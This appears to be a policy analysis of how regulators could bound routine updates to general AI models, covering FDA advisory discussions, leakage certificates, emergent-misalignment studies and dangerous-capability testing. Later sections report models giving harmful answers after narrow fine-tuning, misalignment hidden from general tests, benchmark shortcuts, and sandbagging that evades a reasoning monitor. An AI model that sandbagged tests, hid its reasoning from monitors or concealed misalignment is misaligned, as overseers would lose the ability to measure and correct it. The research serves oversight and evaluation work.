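Suppose a device flags bleeding on head CT scans of adults in emergency departments. Its manufacturer retrains it and tests both versions on the same 1,000 scans, of which 200 show a bleed. The old version catches 184 of the bleeds, a sensitivity of 92%, and correctly clears 760 of the other 800 scans, a specificity of 95%. The new version catches 190 bleeds (95%) and clears 752 scans (94%). The plan allows no loss of sensitivity and a loss of up to two points of specificity, so the manufacturer releases the update.

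The intended use explains every part of that decision. Children's scans don't belong in the test because the device is for adults. The plan allows a few more false alarms because a missed bleed can kill the patient, while a false alarm takes some of a radiologist's time. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) reports the advisers' view that the right performance measures depend on the intended use, and that for a diagnostic device these would generally include sensitivity and specificity.

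Now suppose a developer post-trains a chat model that people use for code, law and medical questions. All the figures below are invented.

| Type of request | Errors before the update | Errors after | Share of use in March | Share of use in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | 17% | 60% | 20% |
| Law | 8% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Medicine | 6% | 7% | 30% | 60% |

Whether the update lowers the overall error rate depends on the mix of requests. It cuts the rate from 14.6% to 13.3% with March's mix but raises it from 9.2% to 9.6% with September's.

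The average also gives a bug that a programmer notices within a minute the same weight as a missed heart attack. A regulator could give medical errors more weight, but the model's properties wouldn't determine how much more.

Requiring the new version to be no worse at anything doesn't help either. If the developer tests 200 types of request, and random variation has a 5% chance of making an unchanged model look worse on each, the model will fail about ten in a typical round of testing. Real trade-offs, like those in the table, would block many of the remaining updates.

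One reply is to infer the intended use from what people do with the model. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar favored defining intended use by real-world use, including which groups use the product. This could work for a hospital tool with a stable set of users, but a chat model's users can change within months, and an update that makes the model better at programming may attract more programmers.

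### What FDA and its advisers said about generative devices

The meeting, on November 20 and 21, 2024, covered medical devices built on generative models. FDA had authorized 950 AI-enabled devices by then, none of them generative or adaptive, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024). The advisers therefore had little experience to draw on when discussing the products FDA expected.

In their briefing, FDA staff wrote that a generative model's ability to take on new tasks can make it hard to confirm the bounds of a device's intended use. For example, software meant to summarize a patient's visit does more than summarize if it invents a diagnosis that nobody raised. Another of their examples is an app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs. FDA generally leaves such apps alone because the risk is low, but a generative version sold for the same purpose might direct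 patients to a different combination of herb and drug.

These examples suggest that the skeptics' problem can arise even when a product has a declared use. However, the staff attributed the problem to generative models that manufacturers do not sufficiently control, and did not conclude that a generative device can never have a bounded use.

Dale Webster, a research director at Google, told the committee that a generative model's possible answers are effectively infinite and lack standard metrics, so people have to judge them. He expected a small set of accepted metrics to emerge quickly for high-impact uses, and much slower progress on methods that cover everything.

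Nina Kottler of the medical practice Radiology Partners showed that evaluators can measure error rates when a model's use is narrow. A panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI-drafted impressions (the report's conclusions). The panel could count these errors because radiologists know what an impression is for, but nobody could produce a comparable figure for a chat model's answers in general.

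The committee also discussed changes that another company makes to the model a device is built on. FDA staff noted that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. They warned that a change in the foundation model's data could bias the device's performance or even affect its intended use. They also said FDA had never authorized an "unlocked" AI device, meaning one whose model keeps changing.

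The advisers had no complete solution. They encouraged manufacturers to provide what information they could about the foundation model and to find ways of reducing the uncertainty where information was unavailable. They also called for new tools to evaluate such models. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a hospital system, suggested monitoring the device's output and separately validating any change to the underlying model. The committee called PCCPs a useful framework for monitoring devices, but its summary contains no proposal for a PCCP covering a foundation model itself.

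FDA returned to the problem in its August 2026 discussion paper. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency asked the public, among other questions, what should happen if a developer cannot fully specify future modifications in advance.

Another idea in the paper could help answer the skeptics. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, writes in its analysis *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that FDA is considering whether to assess generative devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, by testing a range of competencies instead of every possible situation. The proposed tests cover ten areas, such as recognizing emergencies, staying within scope and calculating doses. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests and compare the results with the original ones.

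A doctor's license covers a wide range of patients and complaints, so a regulator evidently does not need an intended use as narrow as reading one kind of scan. But examiners can grade doctors because medicine has an accepted standard of care. To grade a model that gives medical advice, drafts contracts and writes software, they would need a standard for each occupation, and they would still have to decide how much improvement in coding would make up for worse legal advice.

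### What could replace an intended use

A list of severe harms is one possible substitute for a fixed intended use. The European code has one, as did President Biden's now-revoked Executive Order 14110. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order defined a class of powerful models partly by their potential for serious harm, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting those abilities.

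With such a list, the developer knows which dangers to test for after an update, whatever the model's intended use. But the list leaves out ordinary failures, so the chat model in the table could pass every test for severe harm while giving worse legal and medical answers. The list may also omit a severe harm that nobody has thought of, because, as the paper notes, developers may not know all of a frontier model's applications even after building it.

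Capability thresholds set how much ability is too much for each harm on the list. A developer could release an update if, for example, the model still could not break into a well-defended network without expert help. But the thresholds don't limit how much an update may change the model below that level. If the limit on a hacking test were 50 points, an update could raise the score from 10 to 45 and still pass. An update could also pass if it left the model's abilities unchanged but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

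Legislators have found it hard to put a capability threshold into law. The California Senate's May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models that could be expected to match the general performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped this test and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Training cost is easier to check than capability, but it doesn't show whether an update has made a model more dangerous.

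A published behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is broader. It describes how the developer's model should respond, and can cover honesty, refusals and conflicting instructions, which apply to legal and medical questions alike. It therefore comes closest to a general account of what an update must preserve.

Some of the specification's rules make good acceptance criteria. Testers can usually agree on whether a model gave instructions for making a nerve agent. They will agree less often on whether an answer respected the user's judgment while showing concern for the user's welfare. Improving one quality can also damage another. Danielle Bitterman, who spoke to FDA's advisers about language models in medicine, warned that training a model to follow instructions and preferences can make it overly compliant. It might then follow a doctor's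 instructions more faithfully even when they are mistaken. The developer also writes the specification, so it could change a rule and the model in the same update unless the regulator had fixed the specification's version.

A usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, looks more like a device label but is a weaker substitute. It gives the developer grounds to close an account and may help show what the developer intended, but it permits almost everything it does not forbid. A regulator also can't learn much from it about what to test. The people most likely to cause harm with malware are those who ignore a ban on it, so the regulator has to know what the model will do for them.

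Separate envelopes for each application restore nearly everything that an intended use provides. That use can be very narrow, as in the clearance UpDoc announced in June 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes a prescription-only tool in which a conversational service logs a patient's blood glucose, meals and symptoms, and a separate clinical service carries out a physician's insulin-dosing instructions. An update to the language model might make the tool record a reading wrongly, but its maker can test for that error. The update presumably could not rewrite the physician's dosing instructions.

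The maker of an application still depends on the model's developer to say when the model has changed, or to keep the old version available. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate for both in their contracts. The voluntary master file that FDA is considering could include a developer's commitments to give notice of updates. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorize the model for any device use.

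This arrangement becomes awkward for a popular model. If 1,000 companies build on it and an update fails the tests of 50, those 50 need the old version while the other 950 may want the new one. Application envelopes also don't cover people who use the chat model directly, or someone who uses a coding assistant to plan a cyberattack.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection holds against an envelope meant to guarantee that an updated model is as safe as the old one for every use. Nobody could test that claim, and as the table shows, it may have no definite meaning until somebody decides which uses count and how much.

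The objection does not defeat an envelope that makes a narrower claim, for example that a safety fine-tune has not made the model better at hacking. A regulator can check this with a set of hacking tasks, a testing method and a limit on the score, without an account of what the model is for. The second premise is true of medical devices, but the skeptics go too far if they infer from it that only an intended use can determine what a change must preserve.

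A workable scheme could define the model's envelope by severe harms, capability thresholds, and the parts of a behavior specification that testers can grade consistently. Companies that build medical or legal products on the model would test them for those uses. The regulator would have to state plainly what its approval did not cover, because customers could easily mistake that approval for a judgment on the whole model.

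Even then, the objection weakens one part of the specimen envelope. The envelope limits leakage, meaning changes to decisions outside the update's scope, and measures it on 5,000 unrelated prompts. For a device, the intended use would show which prompts to choose. For a general-purpose model, the developer and regulator have to use judgment, and a leakage rate below 1% on recipes and travel plans would be little evidence of low leakage on contract law. The choice of prompts matters most if small training updates often change behavior far from their target.

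## Can the effect of a small training update be bounded in advance?

Small training updates often change behavior far from their target, and an update's description poorly predicts where the changes will appear. A developer can still declare where it expects them, then check before release how many fell elsewhere. *Where Did the Update Go?*, a November 2026 preprint by Muhammad Usama and Muhammad Saad Qadir, defines declared change envelopes and tests whether ordinary updates would pass such a check.

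### From declaration to certificate

Before training, the developer describes the envelope, which is the set of requests where it wants the model's decisions to change, such as all medical questions. It also publishes a hash of the description, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone edited it. Otherwise, the developer could train the model, see which decisions had changed, and then define the envelope to include those requests.

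After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same requests. Leakage, written λ, is the share of decisions outside the envelope that differ:

λ = P(old decision ≠ new decision | request outside the envelope)

The test only compares two models, so it doesn't require correct answers. The developer can run it on ordinary user traffic without paying experts to label it. Low leakage means little if the envelope covers almost everything, so Usama and Qadir also report what share of traffic falls inside it.

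A certificate is a statistical guarantee that leakage does not exceed a tolerance ε. The method has at most a probability α of certifying an update that leaks more than that. The developer checks randomly chosen requests outside the envelope, and after t requests with S changed decisions it can issue the certificate if S/t is below ε and

(t + 1) × P(exactly S changes in t requests, if leakage were ε) ≤ α

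If no decision has changed after t requests, the probability in the formula is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With a 2% tolerance and a 5% error rate, 452 × 0.98⁴⁵¹ is about 0.0499, so an update with no observed leakage can be certified after 451 requests. One changed decision would raise the requirement to 587 requests. In simulations of an update with true leakage of 1%, the median number of requests needed for certification was 2,340.

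Without the factor t + 1, 149 requests would be enough. With it, the method works at every tolerance at once, and the developer can check the results as often as it likes. A developer that fixes the tolerance beforehand can use another test that also allows repeated checks and needs only 172 requests. An ordinary confidence limit isn't valid under repeated checks. In simulations, recalculating the limit every five requests and stopping at the first pass wrongly certified a third of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%. The specimen envelope described earlier avoids this by fixing its sample at 5,000 prompts, provided the developer can't draw a fresh sample after a failure.

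### Most of the changes fell outside the envelope

Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of six models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their main test was a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They counted the option letter to which a model gave the highest probability as its decision.

The study used updates that a company might plausibly want. The medical and legal updates each used 2,000 questions from their field. A policy update used 2,000 news articles to teach the model to file science and technology stories under business. Most of the training used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

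Only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and policy updates fell inside the envelope. Out of every 1,000 questions, 184 were medical. The medical update to Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models studied most closely, changed about 41 of the decisions on those questions and about 81 of the other 816.

Average accuracy did not show this. Outside medicine, the same update raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of decisions switched between right and wrong. About 4.4% went from wrong to right, and 3.3% went from right to wrong. A developer that watched only the average would have released the update without knowing about the new errors.

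The policy update leaked for a reason that was not evident from its description. In the training articles, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C, so the model partly learned to prefer the letter C. Of the decisions the update changed outside news classification, more than 80% moved to C and none moved to D. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage on Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9%, still about ten times the variation between two runs of the unchanged model.

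Models that other people had fine-tuned and published showed the same pattern. Ten of them changed 6–14% of decisions in the pool, while net accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One, an adaptation of Llama to Russian, changed 14.1% of decisions on questions in English.

To test whether the developer could have predicted where the leakage would occur, Usama and Qadir asked a language model which questions fell within each update's scope, and separately measured how closely each question resembled the training data. Neither method predicted well which decisions outside the envelope would change. They scored between 0.42 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trial run with a quarter of the training steps did much better, scoring 0.85–0.96 in seven of eight cases. But predicting the leakage doesn't reduce it, and to hold it to 5% by widening the envelope, the developer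 would have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic.

Leakage did closely follow the new model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old model on requests outside the envelope. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Across all 256 variants, its rank correlation with leakage was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both ranked the variants in the same order. This makes sense because a decision changes only when the probabilities shift enough to make a different option the most likely.

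### Anchoring, and what it costs

If leakage follows divergence from the old model, the developer can train against that divergence directly. In each training step, alongside the medical questions, it gives the model a batch of unrelated ones and penalizes it for moving away from the old model's probabilities. This is called anchoring:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × average divergence from the old model

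The weight β sets how strongly training preserves the old behavior. The unrelated questions need no labels, because the old model's probabilities serve as the target. The table compares ordinary LoRA updates with anchored ones at β = 1. Gains are in percentage points. For the policy update, the gain is the increase in the share of science and technology articles filed under business.

| Model and update | Gain, ordinary | Gain, anchored | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored |
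|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | +2.2 | +2.2 | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | +8.1 | +6.9 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, policy | +82.7 | +84.3 | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | +1.3 | +2.5 | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | +8.8 | +11.7 | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, policy | +83.1 | +83.9 | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary updates could be certified, even at a 5% tolerance. With anchoring, all six could be certified after 200 to 1,750 requests, although the Llama medical update needed a larger β. All six passed again after retraining, this time on questions Usama and Qadir had held back until the end. Anchoring also worked on the smallest and largest Qwen models and for most reinforcement-learning runs, but usually failed on Mistral-7B.

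Anchoring has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, the ordinary Qwen update gained 2.8 points, while the anchored versions gained only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also suppresses both helpful and harmful side effects. When the researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, the certified version took more than 20 minutes on one chip, compared with less than three for the ordinary version. An eight- to tenfold increase would be a serious expense for a frontier model.

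The unrelated questions also have to resemble the traffic the developer wants to protect. Anchoring on general chat text barely reduced leakage on multiple-choice questions, but multiple-choice questions from other sources worked nearly as well as questions from the same pool.

### Where the certificates stop working

The method fails for open-ended answers, which are what people mostly use chat models for. Servers process requests in batches, and changing the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. In a long answer, one changed word can alter everything after it. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged Qwen and Llama models with a different batch size, another model classified 21% of Qwen's chat responses and 11% of Llama's as different in substance. Ordinary updates changed 40–51% of responses and anchored updates changed 23–36%, but no version could be certified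 even at a 10% tolerance.

Rerunning an unchanged model also changed 0.4–1.2% of multiple-choice decisions, so a certificate much below 1% isn't achievable with ordinary server software. This affects the specimen envelope, which allows at most 1% leakage in decisions to answer or refuse. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical updates changed 1.4–2.1% of refusal decisions, compared with 0.3–1.0% for a rerun, and anchoring made no measurable difference. A regulator who applied the specimen's limit to prompts like these would have rejected an update about medical exams.

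The guarantee also weakens as updates accumulate. Four updates, each certified at 5%, guarantee only that at most 20% of decisions outside all four envelopes have changed. After 20 such updates, which a developer shipping two a month would reach in ten months, that limit reaches 100%. Actual drift after four anchored updates was lower, at 4.3% on Qwen and 5.8% on Llama, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% after four ordinary updates.

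A certificate holds only for the mix of requests used in the test. If some kinds of request become twice as common, as law and medicine did in the earlier example of a chat model, the share of traffic affected by leakage could double. The experiments also support the specimen's separate test for requests about serious harm, because one anchored update leaked only 5.3% overall on Qwen but changed about 90% of answers to questions closely related to the facts it had altered.

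The paper is a new preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Each of its updates taught one task with at most a few thousand examples, whereas frontier developers' post-training is much broader. Leakage measures changes in behavior, not dangerous capability. A model could become better at hacking without changing any of its answers in the pool, so a developer would need separate tests to detect the improvement.

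### Emergent misalignment

Usama and Qadir count changed decisions whether or not they are harmful. The changes are clearly harmful in emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad output makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, restate and extend an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unmentioned security flaws.

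The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who complained about their husband hire a hitman. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Insecure code did not always have this effect. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model did not become misaligned in the same way. Training on secure code didn't cause the misalignment either. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. This is a problem for regulators because two updates could contain the same code and produce very different models.

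Training data that looks harmless can also cause misalignment. The same team trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. The sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but no harmful text. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, most often when the format of a question resembled the training data.

Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team selected the eight questions after seeing the results. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had registered beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds (different random starting conditions for the same training). Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became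 misaligned both times, and three others did once.

Smaller models can also become misaligned. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model using nine LoRA adapters of the smallest possible rank. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Large models may be more vulnerable to training on insecure code, but the choice of data seems to matter at least as much as model size.

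Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early may prevent misalignment. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so the developer could have stopped early and lost little coding performance. Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on reckless medical advice, because all 12 became misaligned and none could learn 90% of the task first.

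Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong runs that learned it equally well and stayed better aligned. The positive result also rests on a weak standard of safety, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if its answers were not significantly worse than those of a model trained on secure code. A small test makes this standard easier to meet, as with the update template discussed earlier.

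### Misalignment that a standard test can miss

An envelope could include a test for emergent misalignment, but the result would depend a good deal on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that published rates of misalignment vary with the questions, the model that judges the answers and the passing score. Their own benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous acts. It excludes questions from the training domain, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. Across eight models and 13 training sets, some models had nearly the same overall rate but behaved very differently. A single limit on the overall rate would not distinguish a model that had become deceptive from one that had become abusive.

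Training on harmless examples may hide misalignment without removing it. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a little further training of this kind markedly reduced misalignment. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training, or mixing harmless data into the original set, concealed misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training. A developer whose model failed a general test could therefore add some harmless training and pass without fixing the fault. To detect it, testers would need to see the training data and write prompts that resemble it.

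### Harmless training can weaken refusals

These experiments mostly began with bad data, which a careful developer would try to keep out, but harmless data can also make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that their safety declined substantially, though less than after training on harmful material. The paper's proposed method preserved safety much better, so the damage is at least partly avoidable.

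*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a similar decline in models that take spoken input. After harmless fine-tuning, the models could still recognize harmful requests but refused them less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a compatible explanation for text models, in which fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns safety training into a refusal. If that is right, a test of whether the model recognizes dangerous requests would miss the damage, so the developer has to check how the model responds to them.

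Even harmless data may cause some emergent misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, trained models on aesthetic and scatological preferences with no malicious content. It classed 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned. It used the same eight questions as Betley's team, so its rates may be inflated in the same way.

The medical updates in *Where Did the Update Go?* changed few refusals, and in both directions. This may be because they trained the model on only one letter per question, whereas most fine-tuning uses whole answers. Still, a developer can't assume that refusals will survive an update just because the data is clean.

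### Would limits on compute or data help?

The specimen envelope allows at most 5,000 training examples, used once each. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on 5,400 insecure coding examples, used once each, and their largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, became badly misaligned. In one run, the misalignment began after step eight, or about 1,000 examples, so the specimen's limit would not have prevented it. A smaller model trained on the same data stayed aligned for about 4,000 examples. A regulator could set a safe limit for each model and task only after someone had trained that model on that task.

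The smallest training set in *Where Did the Update Go?*, 400 false facts used five times each, caused the most leakage. The Qwen model learned to avoid whatever answer it would previously have chosen, and it changed 98% of its decisions outside the envelope. Its accuracy there fell to 7.6%, well below chance. Mixing in 400 true facts doubled the size of the training set but reduced leakage to 12.1%.

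Compute is no better as a limit. When Usama and Qadir trained all the weights of the Llama model on the policy task, leakage was 22.7% at a low learning rate and 71.0% at one ten times higher. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and changing it adds essentially no compute. Even two reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen that differed only in their random seed had different leakage rates, 19.7% and 8.6%.

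Training less helps somewhat, but it also weakens the update. Shrinking the policy update to a quarter of its strength reduced leakage to several percent, but the intended change fell from about 83 points to between 36 and 45. Lowering the learning rate worked better for Schreiber and Goldstein. Cutting it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the task performance. An envelope could reasonably cap both the learning rate and the number of examples, since both caps reduce the number of bad updates that reach testing.

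A regulator can't tell from either cap how far the effects of a particular update will spread. A developer can commit to the scope, the tests and the largest acceptable change before training, but it has to measure the actual change on the finished model. Pre-authorization can still save the regulator from reviewing each small fine-tune, as long as the developer can't release one based only on its size or description.

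## Can dangerous-capability tests serve as acceptance criteria for routine updates?

Dangerous-capability tests can serve as acceptance criteria for routine updates while a model stays well below the relevant capability threshold. Once the model approaches or passes the threshold, a capability score is little help in deciding whether to accept an update, and the developer has to show that its safeguards work.

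An envelope needs dangerous-capability tests because leakage does not measure capability. The most convincing evidence comes from studies in which experts watch the model attack real software or novices attempt laboratory work with its help, but a developer can't wait for such a study before every update.

### Cheap tests first, expert studies after an alert

The usual solution is for the developer to run automated tests on every update, with an alert level set in advance for each test. If a score reaches that level, experts examine the model before release. A developer with two updates a month and two alerts a year would need two expert studies a year instead of 24.

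In April 2025, OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and needed tests that could keep up. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the automated tests "scalable evaluations." They measure proxies for a dangerous ability, such as answers to questions about failed laboratory procedures. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a capability threshold. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive," which might be an attack exercise by experts, an outside evaluation or a laboratory study.

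OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has the same two stages. It adds that a low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove the model has it. Such tests suit an envelope, which only has to identify the updates that need no further study. OpenAI has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

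OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through both stages before placing it at the Critical level for cyberattack, the highest in its framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the expert work. Staff had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without suggesting ideas. It produced a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that release. An automated test might have recorded the first exploit as a success and stopped there.

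In February 2025, Google DeepMind described early-warning tests with an alert threshold set to flag models that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. If scores were rising by four points a month and the next round was three months away, the threshold would have to be at least 12 points below the critical level. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, similarly starts with low-cost tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds.

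OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers an incremental update only if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. Someone has to test the update to discover an unexpected increase, so an envelope should require the automated tests for every update.

### What a 200-task test can show

Suppose the old model solves 80 of 200 hacking tasks, or 40%, and the updated one solves 86, or 43%. These figures are an illustration. If each model attempted its own random sample of 200 tasks, the margin of error on the difference, with 95% confidence, would be

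1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 200) ≈ 0.097

or about 10 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 13. A developer that promised to stop any update with a rise of 12 points could not say whether this one qualified. To cut the margin to 3 points, it would need about 2,000 tasks for each model, which is a lot when a single realistic task can take a day.

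The developer can get a much smaller margin of error by giving both models the same 200 tasks and looking at the ones where the results differ. Suppose the new model solves 18 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 12 that the old one solved. The net gain is still six tasks, but the margin falls to about 5 points. If the new model gains only eight tasks and loses two, the margin is about 3 points, the same as in the 2,000-task comparison. Pairing would not help if the two models' results were unrelated, because they would then differ on about 97 tasks. Small updates usually leave most results unchanged, so pairing works best on the kind of update an envelope would cover.

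Having a model attempt each task several times reduces the noise from its varying answers, but does not measure how it performs on kinds of task the test leaves out.

The developer may not need a precise figure for the gain if the alert level is well above the measured score. With 86 successes in 200 (43%), the new model's true success rate is probably no higher than 50%. The update would therefore pass if the alert level were 60% but not if it were 48%, even though the measured score is five points below 48%. A fixed alert level also catches small gains that add up over several updates, because every version has to stay below the same score.

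Many real tests are smaller than this one. OpenAI's four tests of practical biology have between 60 and 322 questions. Its new test of whether a model can break out of software restrictions has 22 challenges, of which Astra solved ten and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. A jump that large is unlikely to be luck, but a test with 22 challenges could easily miss the smaller gain from a routine update.

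### Ceilings and shortcuts

A test stops detecting improvement once a model gets everything right. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests for the same reason and may retire two of its four practical biology tests. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has a similar limit. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

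Developers can write harder tests. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol. But scores on a new test are of little use until the developer sets a new alert level and runs the old model on the same test. An envelope that fixed its tests for several years would probably run out of useful ones, so it should include rules for replacing them.

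A high score can also come from a shortcut. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and exploited that instead. ExploitBench gives full credit for running code on the target, and OpenAI thinks the results may be inflated. ExploitGym, another of OpenAI's hacking tests, counts an attack only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. The same shortcut could therefore pass ExploitBench and fail ExploitGym.

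Grading also affected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI originally scored it on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, with the benchmark's public grader. It later concluded that the grader could not accurately determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, and added an AI agent to check. If a new model's score under the revised grading differed from Sol's original score, the difference could come from the new grading as well as from the model.

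Correcting a score for leaked answers can change it very little. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an answer by an unintended route. It removed the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. That 0.24-point drop would be well within an acceptance criterion's one-point limit.

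An envelope should specify before testing how shortcuts will be counted, and it should require scores both with and without them. Solving a task by a route the test forbids may make the score a poor measure of the intended skill, but a model that can recall a working attack from memory is still useful to an attacker.

### Abilities that a test fails to draw out

A model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore reports each practical biology score twice, the second time counting refusals as correct.

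| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra answered 38 of the test's 60 questions correctly. OpenAI also counted as correct 16 questions that Astra had refused or deliberately left incomplete, which moved the score from well below the threshold to well above it. The adjusted score is an upper bound, because Astra might have gotten some of those 16 wrong if it had tried to answer them fully.

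This matters especially for safety fine-tunes. The update in the specimen envelope trains a model to refuse more requests, so its raw hacking score could fall even if its hacking ability rose. The envelope should use the adjusted score or test a helpful-only version, meaning one trained not to refuse. A helpful-only version can sometimes score lower than the ordinary model. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, while the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher result.

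A test can underestimate a model even when the model doesn't refuse. Better prompts, longer runs or a better scaffold might reveal more capability, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. The safety margin in the European Commission's code must also allow for weak elicitation and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. For example, if outside testers had usually obtained scores eight points higher than a developer's own, the developer could set its alert level at least eight points lower.

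### Models that recognize a test

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only during tests, it has to distinguish them from real use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often do so, even when its reasoning does not mention it. He agrees with Anthropic that this has not distorted the results much, but expects later models to recognize tests more often and mention it less.

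OpenAI tested whether it could catch Astra sandbagging. It told the model to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning, the monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

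Astra did this because OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI only mentioned that someone was monitoring the reasoning, the model did not hide its sandbagging. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that Astra could mislead its testers than that it would. Still, a fall of 16 points is larger than the margin in most of the calculations above, and nothing suggests that 16 is the maximum. A developer cannot solve this by adding more tasks, because the model could underperform on those too.

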